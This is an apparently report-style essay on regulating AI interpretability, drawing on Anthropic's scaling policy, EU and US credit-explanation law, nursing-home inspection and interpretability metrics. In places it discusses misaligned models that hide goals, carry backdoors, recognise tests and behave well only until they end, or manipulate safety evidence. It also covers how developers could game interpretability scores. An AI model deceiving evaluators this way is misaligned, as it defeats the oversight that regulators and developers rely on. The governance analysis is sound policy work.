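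The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, uses an open standard. It lists four thresholds that AI systems might reach, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. At each threshold, it recommends that any frontier developer "make a strong argument" that certain harms will not follow. Anthropic does not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not.

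The threshold closest to interpretability concerns misaligned AI systems, which might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The developer should then argue that the systems will not commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At first this argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the systems cannot do. As the systems become more capable, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of support, including limits on what the systems can access, monitoring of their behaviour, tests of whether they could sabotage something unnoticed, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive.

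Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required for future levels of capability. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to state what kind of argument a developer should make. It began moving in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

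The policy's record of changes shows what happened to some of the specific requirements:

- **A trigger for stronger safeguards.** The first version of the policy required them once a model reached a certain ability to copy itself and adapt on its own. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them, and made it a prompt for further evaluation.
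- **A schedule.** Anthropic had to repeat its comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It found that this pushed teams towards frequent testing at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods, and extended the period to six months.
- **Numbers for testing.** The policy had specified that testers use 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and had required a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements because new research can make a specific method outdated.

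The trigger covered too many cases, and the schedule encouraged people to focus on something easy to count. These examples are useful because they come from people who had to work under the rules. But they are also Anthropic's reasons for loosening its own requirements, and a company that simply found the requirements burdensome might have given the same ones. The examples show that specific rules can become outdated quickly in this field, but not that Anthropic's replacements are equally safe.

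The precise requirements Anthropic has kept mostly cover procedures that can be checked by counting. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and disclose each redaction in the public version. It has also kept one partly numerical threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. That threshold is met if, among other things, the pace of AI progress doubles, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of progress in one year. The company revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, acknowledging that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

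In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness of asking for a "strong argument", which is that one party's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Suppose one developer searches its model for hidden goals with a method that has found eight out of ten planted defects, and another reports two years of use without a serious incident. Both could sincerely call their arguments strong. Anthropic hopes the recommendations will become more specific over time, and it would ultimately like outside parties to judge such arguments (see the section on who decides).

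Requiring a developer to argue that a model is safe is also different from requiring it to understand the model. Anthropic's recommendation on sabotage calls for evidence that models lack a tendency to deceive, but doesn't specify whether that evidence must come from inside the network. A developer might rely entirely on behavioural tests and restrictions on access. Anthropic includes mechanistic interpretability in its plans for itself instead, where it commits to alignment assessments that make meaningful use of it. A legislature could require internal evidence by having developers explain, as part of the safety argument, what they found in the model's activations and how reliable their method was.

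There is a good reason to do that at the highest capability levels, where Anthropic warns that AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the safety argument and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful check on whether key evidence is suspect. Behavioural results would be among the first to be suspected, since a model that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. Internal evidence might expose this, but it would also need checking if AI systems had helped to produce it.

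### A phone contract and the logic involved

European law already contains a vague duty to explain automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Much of this phrase's meaning comes from a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator turned away a customer, CK, after an automated credit assessment found that she could not reliably pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit-scoring company, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court and argued that its trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more.

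In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the law. Among other things, the company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The judgment became final, but the company provided nothing further. When CK asked the Vienna city authorities to enforce the judgment, they refused because they read the standard differently from the court and thought the company had already done enough.

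CK sued again. The new court needed to know exactly what to order, so it appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the company should disclose, including the data about CK that it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores calculated in the same way over the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. She had reason to check it, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford ten euros a month.

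The Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice what "meaningful" required. The judges compared the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance. The English and German words can refer either to how understandable the information is or to its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and intelligible. If a court read "understanding" cumulatively too, it might require all four of the achievements distinguished earlier, including the full explanation that no frontier developer can give.

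In February 2025 the Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The expert's list had included the formula, so in one respect the Court demanded more than the expert had.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might explain that the operator would have accepted CK if she had lived at her address for two more years. The Court required companies to give any information they claim is a trade secret to the supervisory authority or court, which must weigh the competing interests.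 National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the Austrian court still had to determine what CK should receive. The ruling also does not specify how many factors a company must explain or how accurate a simplified account must be. It came more than five years after the judgment CK was trying to enforce. It made the standard much clearer for everyone else but was little use to CK, who had wanted a phone in 2019.

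A neural network would make the remaining questions harder. A company can rerun the model with altered data to see how the score changes, without learning anything about the model's internals. The words "actually applied" seem to require more, since they exclude a plausible explanation that does not match what the system did. A court may eventually have to decide whether behavioural evidence is enough to show that an explanation matches.

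### Specific reasons and four key factors

Two American credit statutes address the same problem in different forms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act sets a standard by entitling rejected applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires disclosure of the key factors that lowered a person's credit score and generally limits the list to four. Anyone can check whether a notice lists more than four factors, but deciding which factors are "key" still involves judgement.

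The implementing regulation has made the first statute's standard more precise. A lender may not simply report that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal policies. This rules out the easiest uninformative answers but still leaves the lender to identify the reasons in each case.

The limit of four keeps notices short but does not make them accurate. If a model combines hundreds of inputs that affect one another, different methods of ranking those inputs can produce different lists, all within the limit. The rule was written for simpler scoring systems, where a factor's contribution is easier to isolate.

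The open wording adapted more readily to complex models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons. On that reading, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to reject people if it is unable to explain the rejections. The duty Congress had written decades earlier therefore worked much like an interpretability requirement, without any amendment. The same flexibility makes the result less secure, because an agency can withdraw guidance far more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. If the bureau did so, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, but they could again dispute what that means.

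### Why more rules can mean less consistency

Officials can apply broad standards more consistently than detailed rules, though a defender of rules who accepts that standards adapt well might expect otherwise. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States. Australia used 31 broad standards, covering such things as residents' privacy and dignity, while American inspectors worked with several hundred detailed federal rules, and the states added their own. The Braithwaites found that the Australian inspectors applied their standards more consistently than the American inspectors applied their rules.

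They use "reliability" in its scientific sense, the consistency of a measure's results, and describe a "reliability paradox" in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less so. An invented example shows how this might happen. Suppose two inspectors visit the same home with a book of 500 precise rules, and each has time to check only 50. They would agree about any rule they both checked. But if they chose their rules at random, they would have only about five in common, and their reports would list mostly different violations. If they had 31 broad standards instead, each could consider all 31. They might disagree about a few, but their overall verdicts could still be closer.

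The comparison has limits. Two countries differ in much besides the wording of their rules, including inspectors' training and how often homes take inspectors to court. The study is also more than thirty years old and did not assign homes to the two systems at random. Consistent ratings can also be inaccurate, since inspectors might agree because they share a blind spot. Still, later research on American inspections has repeatedly questioned whether they accurately establish which homes comply, so the detailed rules did not solve the problem they were meant to solve.

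In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), Braithwaite and colleagues extended the comparison to England. They argue that regulators fix serious problems more effectively when nursing homes also identify their strengths and build on them. A standard leaves room for this because an inspector can take account of something a home does unusually well. Under an interpretability checklist, a developer would get no credit for inventing a better method than the one listed.

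The Braithwaites' finding applies mainly to long rulebooks. It is a weak argument against a single clear rule, such as the ban on letting automated graders see a model's reasoning. It matters more when a legislature tries to cover every kind of model and interpretability method in advance and gives the resulting two hundred pages to a few busy inspectors.

### From single decisions to hidden traits

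Someone outside the regulated business could decide what each of these vague duties required. Courts and regulators interpreted the credit laws, and inspectors visited the nursing homes. CK's first victory achieved little while the enforcing authority accepted the company's own view of its duty to her. When a developer voluntarily promises to make a strong argument, no outsider decides what counts as strong unless the developer agrees to it.

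The credit laws also depend on people knowing they have been affected. A rejected applicant can ask why and complain about a poor answer. Nobody is notified when a model contains a backdoor, so a regulator would have to examine models without waiting for complaints. It would also have to act much faster than the courts did in CK's case, since a developer could release and retire several models in five years.

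Credit explanations mostly concern one output, and the company has to account for a known decision. An auditor looking for a concealed goal doesn't know whether one exists. The European judgment is therefore a better guide to investigating an accident than to deciding whether to release a model.

The nursing-home evidence may apply even less well to AI. Inspectors who disagree about what "dignity" means still know a great deal about how people should treat a frail resident, and they can talk to her. Interpretability researchers have no such shared judgement. AI inspectors given a broad standard might each rely on the method they knew best, and their verdicts could vary as much as those of the American nursing-home inspectors, who had too many rules.

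Part of the European Court's reasoning should carry over, however. A developer that published all of its model's weights would disclose every number used to produce its answers, much as a credit company might disclose its formula. The Court's judgment gives a drafter good grounds to state that such disclosure does not count as an explanation, and to require that any simplified account match what the system actually did.

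## The case for starting loose and tightening later

AI inspectors may not yet agree on what good interpretability work looks like, but they could learn by judging real cases. A legislature could therefore begin with loose requirements and replace them with rules as methods improve. Some supporters of this approach would at first only require developers to disclose what they do, while others would bind them to broad principles immediately, under close supervision.

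### Disclosure first

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. But he opposed a law that would make companies examine their models' internals, "at least at this stage", because the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". In the meantime, he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

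A law of this kind leaves a developer's conduct open, but it can still be precise about reporting. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law provision by provision. Khan considers disclosure the part Congress could set up fastest, because companies and existing laws already provide templates. But under OpenAI's wording, each developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide what to withhold, on grounds "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan would have the law specify what a report must contain, how often it is due, where developers file it, and who resolves disputes about redactions. The regulator would also receive a complete, confidential copy.

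For interpretability, the form could require a developer to name its methods, say which version of the model it examined, state how often those methods find planted defects, and list what it could not explain. Without these requirements, a developer could submit only a paragraph about its research team.

Disclosures under California's SB 53 give some idea of what companies publish in practice. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, protecting model weights and handling incidents. The company says much of the content grew out of practices it had followed for years. A developer could write at length on each of these topics without disclosing whether anyone had examined the model's internals.

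One clear political advantage of disclosure is that legislatures pass it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the modest American state bills that mirror industry practice have become law, while the most pro-regulatory ones gained little support. This supports starting with disclosure, but if bills pass because they mostly write down what companies already do, a later bill that requires something new may not pass.

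Amodei's forecasts also suggest a timing problem. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal and hoped to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they arrive that early and interpretability takes as long as he bet, a legislature that waits for reliable methods will tighten the law years after the models that worried him have arrived.

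### How far Anthropic had moved by June 2026

Fourteen months later, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he had wanted disclosure first. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary policy. He wrote that if a company gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95 per cent of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A statute is much harder to revise than a company's own policy. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence for a better-targeted law.

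By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, most visibly in the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test the most advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

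The policy proposal that accompanied the essay is more detailed and more tentative about blocking models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would give developers six months from the law's enactment to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, receive reasonable answers to its questions, and publish a review. The framework offers several options for blocking a model and suggests that policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch" version and revisit it later. Under one option, the agency would need a listed violation and could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Listed violations would include a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

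Neither document mentions interpretability. An evaluator worried about loss of control could ask what the developer had found inside the model, but "access" might mean only permission to send the model prompts. A developer could satisfy the whole proposal with behavioural evidence alone.

Amodei moved from disclosure to mandatory testing in a little over a year without answering his earlier question about what an interpretability law should require. This may be because lawmakers learn about dangerous capabilities and useful interpretability methods in different ways. When a model shows that it can break into computer systems, lawmakers know roughly what to test the next one for. They wouldn't learn how to examine a model's internals from a similar incident, because somebody first has to show that a method works. A legislature that waits for alarming incidents may therefore tighten its other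 requirements before those on interpretability.

### Binding principles under supervision

Amodei's question is a problem for anyone writing a rule, but a standard can do without the answer. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that policymakers can draft a general principle before anyone knows what conduct would satisfy it. Developers have to work that out, and regulators judge the result, which Schuett and colleagues think is significantly easier than specifying the right practice in advance. (Their "principles" are standards in the sense used here.)

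They would choose the form separately for each requirement, using two sets of questions. The first set determines how specific a requirement should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do the companies' incentives match the purpose of the law?

Poor understanding of the risk or the remedy favours a principle. A need for certainty usually favours a rule. Badly aligned incentives favour either a rule or a principle with close oversight.

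The second set of questions determines whether the legislature, a regulator, or the bodies that write voluntary technical standards should supply the detail. Schuett and colleagues ask how much each one knows, how quickly it can update a text, whether its incentives are sound, and whether someone above it can supervise it. Each level normally adds detail to the one above. A statute might require safe models, a regulation might require tests for dangerous capabilities, and a technical standard might describe how to run those tests.

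Schuett and colleagues then apply these questions to nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023. They describe their framework as a coarse tool and have substantial doubts about the exact positions.

| Practice | How specific for now? | Who should supply the detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy for adding safeguards as models grow more capable | Abstract | Developers, while regulators oversee them |
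| Capability tests and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Abstract, even in technical standards | Developers |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software; standards bodies and developers do more for AI |
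| Labels that identify AI-generated content | Rather specific | Standards bodies, with help from developers |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, though outside access could be more specific | Government institutes outline priorities; researchers choose methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies set goals; developers choose the means |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Developers, perhaps with recommendations from standards bodies |

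The recommendations for specific rules mostly cover practices already established elsewhere. Software companies, for instance, have long paid outsiders to report bugs, and regulators in many industries collect information. Where the practice is new and the expertise is inside AI companies, the recommendation is almost always to keep the requirement abstract.

Regulators can supervise developers closely even while the requirements stay abstract. Schuett and colleagues would give regulators the power to investigate developers and correct bad practice, and they suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Developers might have to submit a safety case before each release. Governments would need to hire experts urgently, because a regulator can't enforce a principle if it can't tell a good safety case from a bad one. As good practices emerged and regulators became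 more competent, the requirements would turn into rules.

This case depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list so that readers can dispute them. They assume, for example, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that companies worth billions can tolerate legal uncertainty. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, though they admit that this could support either principles or rules. A company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the gaps in a rule. Anyone who rejects any of these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start.

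Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, but moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had failed to prevent serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that the first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than industry did, because the American military had developed it. AI regulators begin with less knowledge than the companies, so early rules are riskier for them than for the first nuclear regulators.

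### Applying the criteria to interpretability

Schuett and colleagues mention interpretability only briefly, as research that developers might have to do and as a method that could eventually help assess how people might misuse a model. They take no position on an interpretability requirement. The discussion below applies their questions to that case, which they did not consider, and they might well answer differently.

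Interpretability requirements address dangers that people can describe, such as hidden goals and backdoors, but nobody knows how often ordinary training produces them. It is also unclear which method of examining a model would reduce the danger most. Both uncertainties favour a standard over a rule. However, a legislature can already require developers to save checkpoints, give outside researchers access to the weights, and record how often their interpretability methods fail on models with known defects, because these practices would be useful whichever method proves most effective.

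Legal certainty matters little for most of an interpretability requirement if the developers are few and rich, but it matters more for the parts that cover evidence a developer cannot recreate, such as deleted checkpoints.

Amodei expected companies to profit from interpretability in fields where customers need reasons for a decision, such as mortgage lending. That gives developers a motive to explain individual outputs, but much less of a motive to search for a concealed goal in the week before a launch, when finding one would be expensive. Drafters should therefore not count on commercial demand to produce the kind of understanding that matters most for safety.

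These answers suggest splitting the requirement. The duty to understand the model would begin as a standard, and the duties to keep records, grant access and report as rules. The statute could name the dangerous traits, require developers to argue from evidence about the model's internals that it lacks them, and let a regulator reject the argument. The regulator could write the reporting form and the list of records, since it can usually amend them faster than a legislature can. Technical standards could describe how to build model organisms and report detection rates.

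The statute would also have to settle some definitions from the start. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If developers had to meet an interpretability duty before deploying a model, they could still give outside auditors access to it first. But the duty would never apply to a model used only inside the company, even if the company relied on it heavily.

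One of the seven assumptions, that judging a practice is easier than designing one, looks doubtful here. It may hold in most fields, but an official may need nearly as much skill to check an explanation of a model's activations as the researchers needed to produce it. Auditing games partly avoid this difficulty, because an official doesn't need to follow a team's reasoning to count the planted defects it finds. She would still have to decide whether success with planted defects is good evidence of success with real ones.

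### How a standard hardens

A standard becomes more like a rule as people get better at predicting how an adjudicator will apply it, which can happen without changing the statute. The quickest way is for the regulator to publish guidance on how it reads the text, though guidance is easy to withdraw. The American consumer finance regulator did this for lenders' algorithms in 2022. An AI regulator could start by ruling out inadequate evidence, long before it could say what is sufficient. For example, it might announce that it will give no weight to a report that finds no defects unless the developer has tried the same search on a model with a known defect.

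Decisions about particular models can also make a loose standard more precise over time. If a regulator rejects a safety argument because the developer examined an early version of the model and released a later one, every other developer learns to examine the final version. After twenty such decisions, "sufficient understanding" might have a fairly settled meaning. This works only if the regulator publishes its reasons, which companies will often want to keep confidential, and only if there are enough decisions, which a handful of developers might not generate. Early mistakes can also become part of the standard, because if the regulator accepts a weak method in its first approval, the next applicant will cite that approval.

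Standards bodies offer a third route. Schuett and colleagues write that European Union authorities presume that a company following certain technical standards also complies with the law behind them, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. The technical standards stay voluntary, so a developer with a better method can use it and defend it on its merits. But many of the people who write technical standards work for the industry concerned, and they can be slow to agree. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators keep the power to decide which technical standards carry the presumption.

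A legislature or regulator can get a similar effect directly by creating a safe harbour, a stated practice that counts as compliance. It could declare, for example, that a developer sufficiently understands its model if independent auditors using the developer's methods find eight of ten planted defects. A cautious company gets the certainty of a rule, and the standard still governs everyone else. But few companies will do more than the safe harbour requires. If a new method finds nine defects but costs twice as much, a developer already protected has little reason to adopt it.

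Drafters must also decide whether following the stated practice protects a developer from lawsuits under other laws. OpenAI opposes blanket safe harbours from responsibility for severe harms. Anthropic goes further and proposes that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour under state law. Khan observes that Congress would still have to choose whether to treat compliance as a safe harbour or as evidence of due care. Evidence of due care seems the better choice while methods are still developing, because a court could then ask whether the developer knew of a better method and ignored it.

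### If nobody tightens the text

All of these routes require work, and Khan found that OpenAI's proposal leaves much of it to policymakers. Many of the obligations in the blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, depend on things that do not exist yet. Its most fully specified part is pre-emption, by which federal law would displace state laws on the same risks, while the least specified parts are the measurement methods, the threshold definitions, and the institutions that would assess the models. If Congress enacted the whole package at once, the state laws could disappear years before the federal replacement worked.

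OpenAI would give much of the missing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates advanced models. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies, partly from measurements they supplied. One task would be to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Khan argues that whoever defines that benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral statute that relies on benchmarks written by industry is in effect "an industry regime". She accepts that government needs the companies' expertise, but she wants published methods, independent validation, and a public body with the final say over the text. An interpretability standard would be at least as exposed to industry influence, because most of the people who could turn it into a rule work for the companies it would bind.

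Regulators are as likely to delay tightening the requirements as to be captured by industry. The precedent Khan cites is a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Defining what it means to understand a neural network is surely harder than defining a serious cyberattack.

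The consequences depend on what the law permits in the meantime. OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". The requirement would be weakest when evaluators had too much work to meet their deadlines, and she expects a shortage of expert staff even if CAISI received the roughly $100 million a year that one House draft implied.

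An interpretability standard could fail in the same way, but less visibly. If the regulator never explained what "sufficient" meant, developers would keep filing safety arguments and officials would keep accepting them, perhaps because each looked much like the last. The law would then come to require whatever the industry usually did, without anyone having decided that it should.

### Review dates, expiry clauses and strict defaults

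A drafter can try to prevent this by putting dates in the statute. Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. A similar review of an interpretability standard would force officials to look at it, but they could still leave it unchanged. The review would be more useful if the regulator had to publish the evidence it considered and explain why that evidence did not yet support a rule.

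Expiry clauses put more pressure on officials, but their effect depends on what expires. If the interpretability duty lapses after three years, companies that dislike it only have to wait. It would be better for a concession to lapse. For example, a statute could let developers comply by disclosure alone until a fixed date and require a full safety argument from then on. Expiry can also protect companies from the government. One of Anthropic's options would allow provisional measures against an imminent catastrophe but reverse them after a set period unless a court upheld them.

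A strict default settles what happens if the regulator does nothing. Khan suggests that a missed evaluation deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. ARI and Anthropic would apply the same idea to pre-emption by keeping state laws in force unless Congress enacts a sufficiently strong federal regime, which would give companies that want one national law a reason to help complete it. ARI also insists that the government always keep the authority to act when private assessors fail.

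Until the regulator publishes an interpretability test, the default might be that outside researchers get four months to study each new model before its release. Developers would dislike the delay, so they would probably help finish the test. They would also have a reason to support any test that was quick and easy to pass, so the regulator would still need to make the final decision on its content.

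The default must also be one that a legislature would allow to take effect. If it amounted to a ban on new models, companies would lobby to postpone it and would probably succeed. A few months of compulsory outside access is burdensome enough to matter to companies, but mild enough for them to believe it will be imposed. It is also already scientifically feasible, whereas a statute that demanded a numerical pass mark by 2029 would lead to one being set that year even if no one had found a good one.

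## Whether understanding can be measured well enough for a rule

A pass mark for understanding is useful only if the score rises when a developer understands its model better and is hard to raise in any other way. The five main measures a legislature could use are how much of a network's activity an explanation covers, whether changing the parts it describes has the expected effect, how often auditors find planted defects, how well someone can predict the model's behaviour in new conditions, and what someone can prove about the model.

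### How much of the activity an explanation covers

A single neuron in a language model usually has several unrelated functions, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations by combining a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary. Ideally each of these patterns, called features, corresponds to one idea, such as rhyme or the state of Texas.

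Let x be the activations at one point in a text, x̂ the version rebuilt from the features, and x̄ the average activation over a large sample of text. The share of activity that the features leave out is

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where both sums run over the whole sample. A rule could require this share to be below, say, 10 per cent.

A low figure shows that the features capture most of the activity, but the part they miss may be the part that matters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by training a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests, once from a model's original activations and once from activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. Using the rebuilt activations lowered the classifier's score, which has a maximum of 1, by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds. The autoencoder had discarded information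 that the classifier needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The features also have to mean something. To score this, researchers show a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. The model then uses its description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

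Smith and colleagues show how someone could game the average of these scores. To illustrate their example with invented numbers, suppose a network has 4,000 activations at some point and the dictionary has 100,000 features. Four thousand of the features copy the activations, so the reconstruction is perfect. Each of the other 96,000 responds to one pair of words, which is easy to describe. The average feature then looks highly interpretable, although the features that produce the reconstruction explain nothing. Giving more weight to features that are often active would expose this trick, and limiting how many can be active at once would block it. But a regulator would have to know about the trick before writing the rule, and developers could look for others.

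Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct a model's activations better have not reliably produced more useful features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders on several practical tasks. A post about the research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations better but that this "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks people care about. A developer could therefore improve its reconstruction score every year without getting better at finding dangerous traits.

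### Changing the parts an explanation names

Researchers can test an explanation by suppressing or adding the parts it refers to, as with the refusal pattern described earlier, and then counting how many of its predictions are correct.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Their diagram of its internal steps suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

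Passing such a test shows that the named parts matter, but not that the explanation is complete. In the Dallas example, the diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

A developer could also score well by choosing which behaviours to explain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They study a more readable replacement for the model, which has 30 million features and reproduces the original imperfectly. They also take the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, as given.

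The estimate dates from March 2025 and concerns a model released the previous October, so it is not a current success rate. If a law used such a figure and required developers to explain a quarter of prompts, someone would still have to choose the prompts and decide what counts as a satisfying explanation. Developers who chose their own prompts could pick ones that are easy to explain, such as questions about state capitals.

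An outside examiner could choose the prompts instead, but she would need access to the model's internals to run the test. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research system that lets outsiders run their own analysis code beside a model's weights without being able to copy them. The paper also recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a working group on interpretability. Its proposal would make it easier to repeat an intervention test, but offers little guidance on how to score one.

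### Several explanations for one network

Even when a regulator controls the test, more than one explanation may pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit, meaning every connected part of the network that might produce the behaviour by itself.

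The researchers found 85 different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching the network for parts that behaved like each one. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. A developer could have submitted almost any of these explanations and received a perfect score.

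The problem grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, possibly because less of the network was idle. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

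If two explanations of a model both let people predict and control it, a regulator might not care which is true. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. This position is reasonable when the explanations agree about every case, but much less reassuring if they agree only about tested cases, since a regulator mostly wants an explanation in order to know about the untested ones.

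Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what this would mean for a company that had to file an explanation with a regulator. He had GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Software can search for the circuit behind the answer, but the analyst has to choose several settings, such as how to switch off the other parts and how to score the result. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only options from published software. A fixed program then translated each circuit into the kind of statement that might go into the technical documentation the European Union's AI Act requires.

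He tried 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, located the behaviour mainly in the network's early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5 per cent, located it in the late layers.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed only about 27 per cent of the time, less often than they would have for random circuits. Mahale studied one model and one task, and he warns that the results may not hold for larger models. However, the circuits differed in more than their descriptions. They tended to get a similar share of the examples right, but with little agreement on which ones.

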